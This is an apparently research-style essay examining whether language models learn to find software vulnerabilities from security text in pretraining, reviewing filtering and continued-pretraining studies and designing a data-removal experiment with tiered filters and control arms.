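The post-training explanation is that models learn to find bugs after pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and very little of that text records the work of finding a flaw in a large program, which involves choosing files, running the program, reading the errors and trying again for hours. Reinforcement learning suits this work because a computer can check success, even if nobody has written about the flaw. If an input makes the program read memory it shouldn't, a checking tool detects this, and training strengthens the steps that led to that input.

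Developers can also create the exercises. *CyberForge* (2026) describes a system that inserts synthetic flaws into open-source projects, and reports that models became better at cybersecurity after being fine-tuned on records of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) working on those projects. Tools also matter, and Mythos Preview might have found much less in OpenBSD if it had been unable to run the code.

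### What removing security text would do

Suppose a researcher pretrains two models, one on the full data and one with the security text replaced by other technical writing, then gives both the same post-training. The table shows how the filtered model should compare with the unfiltered one under each explanation. The last row marks where different explanations predict the same result.

| Account | Security knowledge | Vulnerabilities, asked in security terms | Vulnerabilities, asked in plain words | Ordinary bugs | General coding |
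|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security text | Large fall | Large fall | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Code | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Mixed | Large fall | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Post-training | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Same prediction | All four | Security text and mixed; code and post-training | Code, mixed and post-training | All four | All four |

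Three of the five columns cannot support one explanation over another, but the researcher still needs them. If security knowledge does not fall, either the filter missed too much or post-training put the knowledge back. If general coding falls, the filter removed useful programming material along with the security text, so a fall in bug finding would prove little. If security text teaches patterns, removing it might also make a model worse at finding ordinary bugs that resemble vulnerabilities, such as a loop that reads one item too many, but it shouldn't affect whether the model notices that code leaves sales tax out of a price.

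The code and post-training accounts make the same predictions in every column, so researchers can't distinguish them by changing the pretraining data alone. They would have to vary the post-training. Testing models straight after pretraining could also be misleading. If the post-training account is right, these models may find almost no bugs with or without security text, which would look like support for the code account.

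Asking in plain words separates the mixed account from the security-text account, but a plain question can also give the model a hint. "Does this program ever use memory after releasing it?" avoids the jargon but tells the model where to look. A vaguer question, such as whether any input could make the program do something its owner would not want, avoids the jargon without the hint. If a filtered model fails the vague question but passes the specific one, it lacks the habit of looking for bugs. If it passes both and fails only when the prompt uses the term "use-after-free", it lacks the vocabulary.

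Real results will probably fall between the rows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model finds 40 flaws out of 100 when asked in security terms and 38 when asked pointed questions in plain words, while the filtered model finds 24 and 35. The falls are 16 and 3, and the difference between them is

(40 − 24) − (38 − 35) = 13

Rewording the question recovers 13 of the 16 lost flaws, which favours the mixed account. The security-text account predicts that the two falls would be about equal, so the difference between them would be close to zero. The code account also predicts a difference near zero, but with two small falls.

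### Why biology may be a poor guide

The biology experiments mainly tested recall. A question about virus genetics does not contain its own answer, so a model that never read the relevant paper can only guess. A model looking for bugs is given the program, so in that respect bug finding is more like the test in which filtered models received the abstract of a hazardous paper and then answered questions about it well.

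The comparison is inexact because an abstract states the answer, while a function with no bounds check contains no statement that the check is missing. The reader has to know that the function should have one, and the explanations disagree about where that knowledge comes from.

O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works only against precise facts. If they are right, filtering should not remove the skill of following a value through a program. Nearly every file of published code gives practice in that skill, and a developer could not filter out all code and still produce a model that can program. If bug finding is mostly this skill, removing security text should have little effect. But they proposed the conjecture to explain a few results they already had, so it is a reason to run the experiment but only weak evidence of what the experiment will find.

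Some flaws depend on obscure facts about particular systems. Many websites store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, and compare hashes when someone logs in. PHP's `==` operator compares two pieces of text as numbers if both look like numbers. A hash made of "0e" followed only by digits looks like zero times a power of ten, so PHP treats any two such hashes as equal. An attacker can therefore log in to an account whose hash has this form with a different password whose hash also has it. A reviewer who didn't know this rule could follow the login code line by line and see nothing wrong. The rule is in PHP's documentation, but most people probably learn from security writing that it can break a login.

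Filtering might remove much of a model's ability to find flaws like the PHP one while barely affecting its ability to find missing bounds checks. An average over all kinds of flaw would hide the difference. A simple test is to state the rule about `==` in the prompt. If a filtered model then finds the PHP flaw it had missed, it had lost a fact but kept the skill, much as the filtered biology models had.

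### Whether a model could work out what it never read

A capable enough model might not need the removed text to find bugs. Critics of filtering made this argument about dangerous knowledge in general. A filter removes explicit statements but leaves the general knowledge that they follow from. A model that has never read how to build a bomb has still read physics and chemistry, and a user could ask it for a small device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. News reports, novels and engineering textbooks contain more of the relevant information. Combining this information takes the same reasoning that makes the model useful for other work, so a developer can't remove that reasoning without ruining the model.

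One reply is that reasoning cannot supply every fact. Even someone who understands biology well can't deduce the result of an experiment that could have gone either way. A weaker reply is that this kind of reconstruction is closer to invention than to recall, and that language models are bad at invention. That reply is less convincing than it was in 2025, because models now find flaws nobody had reported. The biology results also count somewhat against the critics. When O'Brien's team scored each answer separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, so it evidently was not reconstructing much. However, the model was small and weak at reasoning. Some readers concluded instead that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very capable.

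The argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a model with tools can check a guess immediately, for example by running the price function with n set to 5000, while testing an idea about a virus requires a laboratory. A model could even discover PHP's rule by comparing a few hashes, but only if it tried this. Reconstruction therefore still depends partly on a habit of checking, which a model may learn from security text. If the argument holds, filtering would reduce bug-finding ability less as models improved, and the effect measured in small models would be larger than the effect in large ones.

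### What happens when researchers add security text

Several teams have added security text to an existing model, which is much cheaper than pretraining a new one without it. Yu's team continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, with two passes through about 2.8 billion tokens of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at Cisco, which trained the plain pretrained version of the same model on 5.1 billion tokens to produce Foundation-Sec-8B.

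Both teams used tests built around two public catalogues, CVE and CWE. Each CVE entry describes one known vulnerability in a particular product, while CWE lists general kinds of weakness, such as reading past the end of a list. In the table, the first score in each pair belongs to the original Llama model and the second to the model with added security text.

| Test | What the model does | Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B |
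|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP | Answers questions from a professional certificate | 70.7% → 72.3% | – |
| CTI-MCQ | Answers questions on threat intelligence | 64.2% → 66.8% | 62.3% → 66.2% |
| CyberMetric | Answers general security questions | 85.6% → 86.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| SecEval | Answers questions in nine security fields | 49.7% → 50.1% | – |
| SecBench | Answers security questions, many from a contest | – | 73.5% → 72.3% |
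| CTI-RCM | Matches a CVE description to a CWE category | 59.1% → 67.8% | 63.0% → 72.0% |
| CTI-ATE | Extracts attack techniques from a report (F1) | 0.27 → 0.31 | – |
| CTI-VSP | Predicts a severity score (average error, lower is better) | 1.27 → 1.09 | – |
| MMLU | Answers questions on 57 general subjects | 67.6% → 66.3% | 61.7% → 59.3% |
| Bug finding | Looks for flaws in source code | Not tested | Not tested |

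The gains on the plain knowledge quizzes are small, at most four points, and Foundation-Sec-8B lost about a point on SecBench. Both models gained about nine points on matching a vulnerability's description to its category. That gain raised Foundation-Sec-8B to the level of a version of Llama nearly nine times its size, which scored 70.9%. But the task starts with a description of a flaw that someone has already found, so it tests whether a model can name the flaw's category. Under the mixed account, this is what security text teaches. The other three accounts predict the same gain, since security knowledge comes from security text under all four.

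Yu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 15.9%, but about half of it comes from the severity test. Their total, which rose from 2.29 to 2.66, is the sum of the scores on six tests minus the average error on the severity test. The four quizzes account for only about 15% of the rise. Without the severity test, the total rises by 5.2%.

More security text did not always help. Yu's team also trained a version only on its hand-collected documents, about 191 million tokens, just over half of which came from half a million vulnerability records. Its score on matching descriptions to categories rose by only two points, even though vulnerability records seem especially relevant to that task. The set of security pages from the web produced a gain of nearly eight points, but it was more than ten times as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of text is better. Cisco's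 researchers tested a Primus model trained on the hand-collected set and found no gain on the matching task, although it did better than Llama on the threat-intelligence questions.

Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, went further by combining continued pretraining with post-training. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on about 11.7 billion tokens of web text, mostly about security but with some general educational pages, and then on a smaller curated collection. Post-training used 266,000 generated security conversations and general instruction data, followed by preference training. They report that RedSage beat other models by up to 5.59 points on security benchmarks and up to 5.05 points on general ones. We can't tell from these figures what the security text contributed, because the general instruction data could easily have raised both scores. A language model wrote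 the questions in RedSage's own benchmark from documents in the curated collection, so part of that test measures how well RedSage remembers its training text.

None of the tests that these three teams describe requires a model to find an unknown flaw in a program. Kassianik and colleagues say that their model is "not designed or optimized for coding tasks". The training material also tends towards explanation. In *MiST* (2026), a newer dataset for midtraining on security, educational text makes up 63% of the tokens and security analysis 7.5%. The experiments are good evidence that security text teaches models to talk about vulnerabilities, but almost no evidence about whether it helps them find bugs.

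Even if adding security text greatly improved bug finding, that would not show that models need such text to find bugs. The text might speed up learning that could also come from more code, or the gain might not come from the security content. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that training on a security dataset improved a four-billion-parameter model and that reformatting the data improved it further, so practice with a certain form of question can apparently raise scores too. Neither Trend Micro nor Cisco reported a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary technical text, which would have helped to separate these effects.

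A small gain would be just as hard to interpret, since Llama had presumably been trained on much security text already. Suppose the first billion tokens of security text add 20 points to a model's bug-finding score and the next five billion add 2. A team that adds those five billion tokens to a model already trained on the first billion would measure a 2-point gain and might conclude that security text hardly matters. A team that trains the model without any of the six billion tokens would measure a 22-point drop. The second experiment is the relevant one because the dispute is about how well a model could find bugs without any security text.

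### Removing a cybersecurity domain

Two pretraining studies from 2026 come close to the missing experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) mention cyber misuse among their concerns, but they removed medical text. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters on educational web text without the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest model, filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects.

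Biology, the field closest to medicine, was harmed about a third as much as medicine. If programming is as close to security as biology is to medicine, removing a lot of security text could substantially harm ordinary coding, contrary to what all four accounts predict. But this study removed a very large share of the corpus, and a filter for security text would presumably remove far less.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that the filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. When they also trained the filtered model against medical text throughout pretraining, it needed 2.09 million. The fast recovery in predicting text does not show that only names were missing, because medicine is full of facts. Quick relearning therefore does not establish the mixed account, even though a model that lacks only names and habits should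 need little text to acquire them.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed a domain they call cybersecurity. They wanted to let a developer offer different users different versions of one model. Their method, GRAM, works much like the selective gradient masking that Shilov's team tested on biology, except that each restricted subject has its own small block in every layer of the network, and the developer can later switch these blocks off. They compared GRAM with ordinary filtered models, which are the relevant ones here.

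The main models had 800 million parameters. All of them trained on a common set of about 16 billion tokens, with 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of code and 160 million from general scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp and cybersecurity, with 40 million tokens each. Each filtered model trained on the common set and at most one restricted subject, so four of the five versions had no cybersecurity papers in their training data. The team trained every version three times from different random starting points.

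The removed material, a quarter of one percent of the training data, consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, which are far from what a bug hunter would mean by security text. The researchers labelled whole datasets and did not search inside them, so any advisories in the web pages and security commits in the code evidently stayed in every model's training data. Their example of what the filtered model had lost was a sentence about attacks that make another AI model misclassify its inputs, a security research topic that has nothing to do with finding flaws in ordinary software.

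Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and converted the results into a compute ratio. They first fitted a curve to the unfiltered model's loss L after s training steps:

L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α)

They then used the curve to find the step at which the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's final loss, and divided that step by the step for the unfiltered model's own final loss. If the unfiltered model trained for 20,000 steps and reached the filtered model's loss at step 12,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means no loss of ability. Even a perfect filter will not bring the ratio near 0, because a model learns a lot about the wording of security papers from other scientific papers.

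The filtered models averaged 0.99 on the common data, so the removal appears to have barely reduced their performance on other subjects. A second experiment, with models of 400 million parameters, makes this less certain, because a model trained without any of the four restricted subjects scored only 0.92 on the common data. The researchers suspect that the missing subjects had been helping with the rest. They also hid half of the labels, so that a filter would let half of the restricted text through. The filtered model then scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.60 under GRAM. A filter that misses half of the security text in a corpus might likewise leave most of the knowledge in place, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that security text does not matter.

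The team also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material. The trend is an average over cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes.

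The reconstruction argument predicts the opposite, since a more capable model should be better at working out what it never read. The result is therefore some evidence against reconstruction of knowledge, at least in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It is much less informative about skill, because predicting the next word of a security paper depends heavily on knowing the field's terms and findings, and the team did not ask any of the models to find a flaw in a program.

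## Deciding which text counts as security text and removing it

Removing "cybersecurity" text can leave advisories and security commits in place, as the GRAM experiment shows, so the result depends on what the researcher counts as security text. The term covers both a short database entry and a chapter of a C textbook, and deleting the chapter would also remove much ordinary programming material. Researchers could therefore remove security text in four steps, starting with text that programmers rarely need and ending with text they use every day.

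### Four tiers of removal

| Tier | What the researcher removes | What the removal tests | Useful knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | CVE and CWE entries, vendors' notices, news items that repeat them | Whether models need names and short descriptions of flaws | Which versions of a product are unsafe |
| Writeups | Exploit writeups, solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles, hacking tutorials | Whether models need worked examples of a search for a flaw | Debugging, memory layout, network protocols |
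| Commits | Security-labelled commits and the discussions attached to them | Whether models need labelled examples of faulty code and its repair | Examples of careful repairs in real projects |
| Guides | Secure-coding guides, textbook chapters, forum answers, documentation for code analysers | Whether models need any explicit teaching about unsafe code | How to check input, manage memory and store passwords |

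Each arm removes its own tier and every tier above it in the table. Comparing two neighbouring arms therefore measures the effect of removing the extra tier when the tiers above it are already gone. This comparison can mislead if a model can learn the same thing from either of two tiers. Suppose advisories and commits are each enough to teach a model about missing bounds checks. Removing the advisories would change nothing, and removing the commits as well would cause the whole drop in bug finding. A researcher might then credit the commits, although the advisories alone would have worked equally well. An additional arm that removes only the commits would reveal the mistake, because bug finding would not drop.

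The documents in these tiers differ greatly in length and content. In the collection Suryanto and colleagues assembled for RedSage, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue, supplies 194,134 entries of about 310 tokens each, while the 596 puzzle solutions average about 18,500 tokens. An advisory usually gives only the result of a search for a bug, while a puzzle solution tends to show the steps that led there. If removing the puzzle solutions hurt bug finding much more than removing the advisories, that would suggest that models learn from examples of searching.

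The guide tier is the hardest to interpret. A textbook passage warning that C does not check array bounds is security text, but it also states a basic fact about C. A model trained without such passages may become worse at programming in C, so a fall in bug finding could come from either the missing security knowledge or the weaker grasp of C.

A researcher can't simply borrow a definition of security text from corpora built to train security models, because those corpora serve a different purpose. About 45% of one 700-million-token part of the RedSage data comes from computer education sites, and another 29% consists of technical standards for the internet. Over half of a smaller, more carefully sorted part is manuals for command-line tools. Deleting all this would remove a lot of text that isn't about security. Corpora can also be too narrow. For *MiST*, a language model cut 7,916 security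 blog posts to 2,995 by discarding purely defensive commentary and other posts without concrete accounts of threats. That is reasonable for choosing training data, but a discarded post may still explain what a buffer overflow is.

A 2023 proposal for keeping security knowledge out of leading models defined that knowledge by subject. It listed known vulnerabilities and exploits, classes of vulnerability such as heap overflows, exploitation techniques, the defences that operating systems use against them, and security tools. It also mentioned two debatable items, technical accounts of real attacks and the source code of common targets such as Linux's networking code. It did not list commits. The list suits a developer who wants a less dangerous model, but much of it concerns exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Removing Linux's networking code would also confound an ablation, because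 the model might then do badly on that code only because it had never read it.

The proposal assumed that security text is easy to detect and fairly self-contained. That is probably true of advisories, but it is much less true of text about null dereferences, one of the listed vulnerability classes, in which a program follows a reference that points to nothing. Null dereferences are also among the most common causes of ordinary crashes, so a filter would have to distinguish an account of an attack from a beginner's question about why a program stopped.

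### What to do with commits

The commit that repairs the shop's price function might look like this, with the message first and a plus sign marking the new line:

```
 fix out-of-bounds read

 int price(int n) {
+    if (n < 0 || n > 9) return -1;
     return prices[n];
 }
```

Deleting the commit removes both the message and the change. Stripping only the message removes the name of the flaw, but the model can still learn from the code, which shows a function before and after a check is added. In a similar example from *CommitShield* (2025), a study of how to trace flaws through a project's history, four added lines stop a program from crashing on empty values, and a programmer could guess their purpose without the message.

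An experiment could include both treatments. If stripping the messages reduced bug finding as much as deleting the commits, that would suggest the labels mattered, consistent with the mixed account. If deletion reduced it much more, the contrast between faulty and repaired code would matter too. But the two effects may be too small to separate, because labelled commits are a tiny part of all public code.

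#### Fixes that never mention security

Many security fixes have no label to remove. Developers often hide the purpose of a fix because attackers can read the public change before most users have installed it. *Fixseeker* (2025), which describes a tool for detecting such fixes, notes that disclosure guidelines recommend not mentioning security in the commit message. According to *SPI* (2021), developers make almost 70% of security patches before the vulnerability becomes public.

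The share of security fixes that are silent depends heavily on the project and on which words count as security terms. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) reports that 15% of security fixes in the network tool Wireshark matched no security term, compared with 37% in Linux and as many as 99% in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Islam (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, searched 50,673 messages from commits linked in vulnerability databases, using a broader dictionary that included general words such as "fix" and "bug". None of its terms appeared in 15.6% of the messages from GitHub, against 1.9% of those from other code-hosting sites. The share without any of these terms was under 1% for Linux but about 22% for Java packages in the Maven collection and 23% for Rust packages. A filter that searches messages for such terms would therefore catch a larger share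 of the fixes in Linux, which is mostly C, than of those in Java or Rust. If a model trained on the filtered data got worse at finding bugs in C but not in Java, the reason might be that the filter missed more of the Java fixes, rather than a difference between the languages.

Looking up fixes in the databases helps only a little. Islam found that about one record in ten links to a fix. The links yielded 84,435 distinct commits, though some may lead to the commit that introduced the flaw. Many of the remaining records presumably concern software whose code is not public. The same fix can also appear under several identifiers, because developers copy it to each version of a program they still maintain. In Islam's data, 29,367 of 80,695 messages repeated another message. Deleting only the listed commits would leave some copies behind, so the filter should also search for matching messages and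 changes.

Silent fixes should probably stay in every arm. They fall outside the definition of security text because they do not name or explain a vulnerability, and nobody could remove them all without also removing many ordinary repairs. Keeping them limits the conclusion, because a filtered model that still found bugs might have learned from thousands of unlabelled repairs. A developer would still learn from that result that filtering out explicit security writing is not enough to prevent bug finding.

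#### How to find the labelled ones

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected security fixes to train models to write safer code. They started with over 145 million GitHub commits. They searched the commit messages for keywords associated with each kind of weakness and discarded commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, which left 150,000. They then ran CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of flaw, on the code before and after each commit. It could analyse only about 25,000 cases, mostly because the others depended on missing libraries. In 1,211 of those, it found a flaw before the commit and none after. After cleaning and balancing, the final set had 465 examples.

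He and colleagues wanted every example in their dataset to be correct and could leave out thousands of doubtful commits. A researcher running an ablation should instead remove the doubtful commits from the pretraining data, because a missed fix may teach the model something and losing an innocent commit does very little harm. Their 150,000 candidates were only about 0.1% of the commits they searched, so it would make sense to keep the keyword search and skip CodeQL. The researcher should also drop the size limit, since *Fixseeker* found that fixes touching several separate places in the code were more likely to address serious vulnerabilities (69% against 57%), and these fixes are presumably longer on average.

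#### Old and new versions in repository snapshots

Removing a commit from pretraining data does not remove the code it changed, because much of the code in that data comes from snapshots, which are copies of a project's files at one moment. The Stack v2, a large public collection, holds about 900 billion tokens in over 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Most of the collection comes from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The Stack v2 also includes issues and pull requests, in which developers report problems and discuss proposed changes, so a filter for the commit tier has to search those too.

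Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, traced the files in this collection through the history of nearly all public projects. About 17% of the file versions in the full collection had a newer version somewhere, and about 17% of those had received a bug fix, judging by the commit messages. In a smaller edition with near-copies removed, 19,944 files still contained code that somebody later changed to fix a known vulnerability, and these fixes covered 6,947 CVEs. The true number is probably higher, since the search relied on commit messages that mention a CVE number.

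Copying between projects makes this worse. About 15% of the file versions in the full collection appeared in more than one project. When developers fix a flaw in the original project, the copies elsewhere often keep it. A model may train on the price function with its check in one project and without it in another, even if the researcher has deleted the commit that connects them. Removing near-copies reduces the problem because it usually leaves only one of the two versions, though the remaining version may be the faulty one.

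These files should also stay in every arm. They contain unlabeled flaws, and removing them would change the amount and kind of code that the model trains on. If they stay, every arm will include plenty of flawed code, and the experiment will test whether a model needs people to point out the flaws.

### From keywords to human checks

O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text with a keyword list followed by a classifier, and the same approach suits security text. Some keywords identify it almost perfectly. Every CVE number has the same form, so a simple search will find most advisories and many of the pages that discuss them. Other keywords also have meanings unrelated to security. Web designers write about "text overflow", and programmers use "dependency injection" to organise code. A long keyword list should therefore pick out candidates for the classifier to judge.

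Several groups have searched the web for security text to train on. Their methods would also work for removing it, and their results give an idea of how much there is.

| Corpus | How the group chose text | Where it searched | Tokens found | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus | Small classifier trained on hand-collected security text | FineWeb | 15.3 billion | 2.57 billion |
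| RedSage | Larger classifier trained on labelled posts and papers | FineWeb | 89.8 billion | – |
| Alpha-Root | Links between websites | FineWeb-Edu | 3 billion | 0.71 billion |
| CyberSecurity-100B | Keywords, then a simple classifier | Nemotron-CC-v2 | 4.4 billion (English) | – |

The Primus and RedSage teams both searched FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, but the RedSage classifier selected nearly six times as much text as the Primus classifier. The RedSage selection was 0.52% of the 17.2 trillion tokens searched. (The RedSage paper also gives the share as 0.77% in one place, but the token counts support the lower figure.) The amount of security text on the web is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, mainly because the classifiers differ in what they count as security text.

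Yu and colleagues trained the Primus classifier on their hand-collected documents and ten times as many random web pages. It gives each page a score from 0 to 1. To choose a threshold, the team had GPT-4o judge 50 pages from each range of scores. They set it at 0.003 because more than 60% of the pages with higher scores were about security, and the share fell below half for lower scores. An ablation should set the threshold lower. If 40% of the pages just under 0.003 are about security, a team collecting security text can reasonably leave them out, but an ablation using the same threshold would leave that security text in its filtered corpus.

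*CyberSecurity-100B* (WhitzardAgent Team, 2026) lowered its threshold for selecting Chinese security text from 0.93 to 0.50, which cut the share of security pages it missed from 8.9% to 0.7%. Precision, the share of selected pages that were about security, fell from 100% to 94.8%. These results come from test data that probably contained far more security text than the web does, since a third of the training examples were about security.

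The mix of test data matters a great deal, as the RedSage classifier shows. Suryanto and colleagues report a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 90.2%, recall being the share of security texts that the classifier found. With their overall accuracy of 97.3%, these figures imply that about a sixth of the test texts were about security and that the classifier wrongly selected about 1.2% of the others. If only 0.5% of web pages are about security, the same error rates would give

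precision = (0.005 × 0.902) / (0.005 × 0.902 + 0.995 × 0.012) ≈ 0.27

If the classifier's 1.2% false-positive rate on the test set held for web pages, nearly three quarters of the pages it selected would not be security text. The real share is probably lower, because the classifier selected only 0.51% of FineWeb's pages, and a 1.2% false-positive rate would have wrongly selected more pages than that. The classifier evidently behaves differently on ordinary web pages than on the test set, so its test scores can't predict how well it would work as a filter.

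Mahara (2025), in *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, selected websites instead of classifying text. The method starts from a list of known security sites and uses the links between more than 100 million websites to find the group of sites around them. Mahara then kept the pages from those sites that were also in FineWeb-Edu, which took eight hours. The resulting corpus, Alpha-Root, includes pages that a keyword search might miss because of their unusual vocabulary. But the method misses security answers on general programming forums, and it includes a security company's job adverts along with its research. It could be quite useful alongside a classifier, since the two methods should make different mistakes.

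#### Checking by hand

People then have to check samples of what the filter removed and what it kept. A few hundred removed pages will give a fair estimate of precision, but recall is much harder to estimate. If one kept page in 4,000 is about security, someone who read 10,000 random kept pages would expect to find only two or three.

It is better to sample most heavily from pages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and to take smaller samples from the rest. A second check is to collect security pages another way, such as by following the references in NVD entries, and count how many the filter caught. The reviewers should also record the tier of each missed page, because a filter could catch 99% of advisories but only half of the relevant forum answers and still have a high average catch rate.

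#### Duplicates

Deduplication cut the 20.3 million pages that Primus selected to 3.4 million, so each distinct page appeared about six times on average. Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so a classifier that misses one will often miss the others. When a page scores near the cutoff, small differences in the surrounding text can lead the classifier to remove some copies and keep the rest.

MinHash, the deduplication method the Primus team used, compares short runs of words to find documents that are roughly three quarters alike or more. A researcher could run it on the whole corpus and delete everything that closely resembles a page the filter has already removed. The same deduplication should apply to every arm, including the unfiltered one. Otherwise, the arms would also differ in how often they repeat ordinary text.

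### How much the filter takes and leaves

To illustrate the size of the errors with invented figures, suppose that 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus is security text and that the filter has a recall of 95% and a precision of 60%.

- Security text in the corpus: 500 billion × 0.005 = 2.5 billion tokens
- Security text removed: 2.5 billion × 0.95 = 2.375 billion
- Everything removed: 2.375 billion / 0.60 ≈ 4 billion
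- Innocent text removed: 4 billion − 2.375 billion ≈ 1.6 billion
- Security text left behind: 2.5 billion − 2.375 billion = 125 million

The 1.6 billion non-security tokens removed by mistake are only about 0.3% of the corpus, but most will concern networks, operating systems and low-level programming, the subjects that a classifier most easily confuses with security. Losing them could make a model slightly worse at finding bugs for reasons unrelated to security text, so the experiment needs suitable replacement data and a control in which random text is removed.

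The 125 million tokens left behind are a bigger worry. They are only one token in every 4,000, but about twice the size of the NVD text in the RedSage data. Later experiments cast some doubt on the 2023 proposal's claim that some misses would not matter because models need a great many examples to learn. Shilov's team saw quick gains from a little leftover Spanish. The filtered model of Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up, less than a thousandth of the number left behind in this example.

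That comparison probably exaggerates the danger. Retraining gives the model the missing material all at once, after it has learned everything else, whereas the text a filter misses is scattered through pretraining. The retrained model also caught up at predicting medical text, which is a different task from finding a flaw. But a filter misses the pages that look least like security writing, and nobody has measured whether these are mostly passing mentions that teach nothing or forum answers that explain exactly why a line of C is unsafe.

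If the filtered model is much worse at finding bugs, the security text the filter missed can't explain the drop, and the true effect of security text is probably larger than the measured one. If bug finding barely changes, either security text was unnecessary or the 125 million tokens left behind were enough. A researcher could help distinguish these explanations by training more models with known, larger amounts left in. If leaving ten times as much made no difference either, it would be harder to argue that the residue had taught the skill, though both amounts might still be more than a model needs.

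### Leaks through code and synthetic text

Some security text sits inside files that are otherwise plain code. A comment above the price function might read "prevent attackers from reading past the end". A test named `test_rejects_out_of_bounds_read` might call the function with n set to 5000, which both names the vulnerability and gives an example attack. Changelogs often mention CVE numbers too. A classifier trained on web pages may miss all of these, because one revealing line has little effect on a long file's score.

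Deleting every such file would remove a lot of careful code, since the projects that test for attacks are probably the better-maintained ones. Removing only the revealing words is less destructive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering individual tokens because they can differ in how much they influence what a model learns. Glarou and Jaggi tried a version of the method on medical text, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder and not training the model to predict them. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed about twice as much retraining as one trained on data with whole medical documents removed. In code, the filter could blank the comment and give the test a neutral name, though the input of 5000 would remain. The filter would also have to rename the test everywhere it appears, or the program might break.

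Security text can also get past an English keyword list if it is written in another language. English makes up 96% of the comments and built-in documentation in the Python files of *The Stack* (2022), the predecessor of The Stack v2, so an English list should cover most of them. Web text is more varied, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the internet's many languages among the things that make filtering difficult. *CyberSecurity-100B* required a separate classifier for Chinese. The simplest solution for a small experiment is to train every arm on English text and code only.

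Synthetic security text may be the hardest kind to remove. Developers increasingly pretrain on text written by other models, and those models were themselves trained on security text. *CyberSecurity-100B* draws on a web collection that includes rephrased pages and generated questions and answers. A rephrased page may have no web address, so a filter that selects pages by website would miss it. The Primus team had four models rewrite some of its security documents as blog posts, textbook passages and questions with answers. In *Secure-Instruct* (2025), models write faulty code from CWE descriptions and then repair it, which produces something close to a security commit even though no commit existed.

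A good classifier should catch synthetic text that openly discusses vulnerabilities, but it can't do much about ordinary programming exercises written by a model that has learned security habits. If asked for a beginner's lesson on lists in C, such a model might add a bounds check and a sentence about why it matters, and it might do this in thousands of lessons. A model trained on the filtered data could then learn from these lessons much of what it would have learned from security advisories, even though no single lesson looks like security text.

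Filtering alone won't solve this, so the researcher should choose sources that contain little synthetic text. Web pages collected before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, contain relatively little of it, and human-written code from the same period is plentiful. A model trained on these sources won't have seen newer languages and libraries, but this matters little if the test programs are equally old. If the training recipe does need synthetic text, the researcher could generate it with a model trained without security text. That means pretraining on the filtered data twice, once for the model that writes the synthetic text and once for the model that trains on it, and the first model may be too weak to write good text.

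## Designing the training runs and their controls

Removing the four tiers of security text from the corpus separately and in combination would take many training runs. A plan with fewer runs groups advisories, writeups and guides together as prose, and treats commits and their attached discussions separately.

### Six arms

| Arm | Security prose | Security commits | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
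| Unfiltered | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Prose removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Messages stripped | Kept | Code kept, messages and discussions removed | Kept |
| Commits removed | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Everything removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Random removal | Kept | Kept | A matched amount removed |

In every arm except the unfiltered one, replacement data fills the gap. The main comparison is between everything removed and random removal. To see why, call the security text S, an equal amount of similar but ordinary text M, and the replacement data R. The rest of the corpus is the same in all three of these arms:

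- Unfiltered: rest + S + M
- Everything removed: rest + M + R
- Random removal: rest + S + R

The random-removal and everything-removed models differ only in whether they read ordinary text (M) or security text (S). Both also read the replacement data (R), so its effect should roughly cancel when they are compared. Comparing the everything-removed model with the unfiltered one instead swaps S for R, so the result depends on what R is. Suppose, with invented scores, that the unfiltered model finds 40 flaws out of 100, the random-removal model 42 and the everything-removed model 35. The unfiltered model finds 5 more flaws than the everything-removed model, but this compares security text with the replacement data. The random-removal model finds 7 more than the everything-removed model, which is the difference between security text and ordinary text. The two results differ by 2 because the replacement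 data evidently helped the model find 2 more flaws than the ordinary text it displaced.

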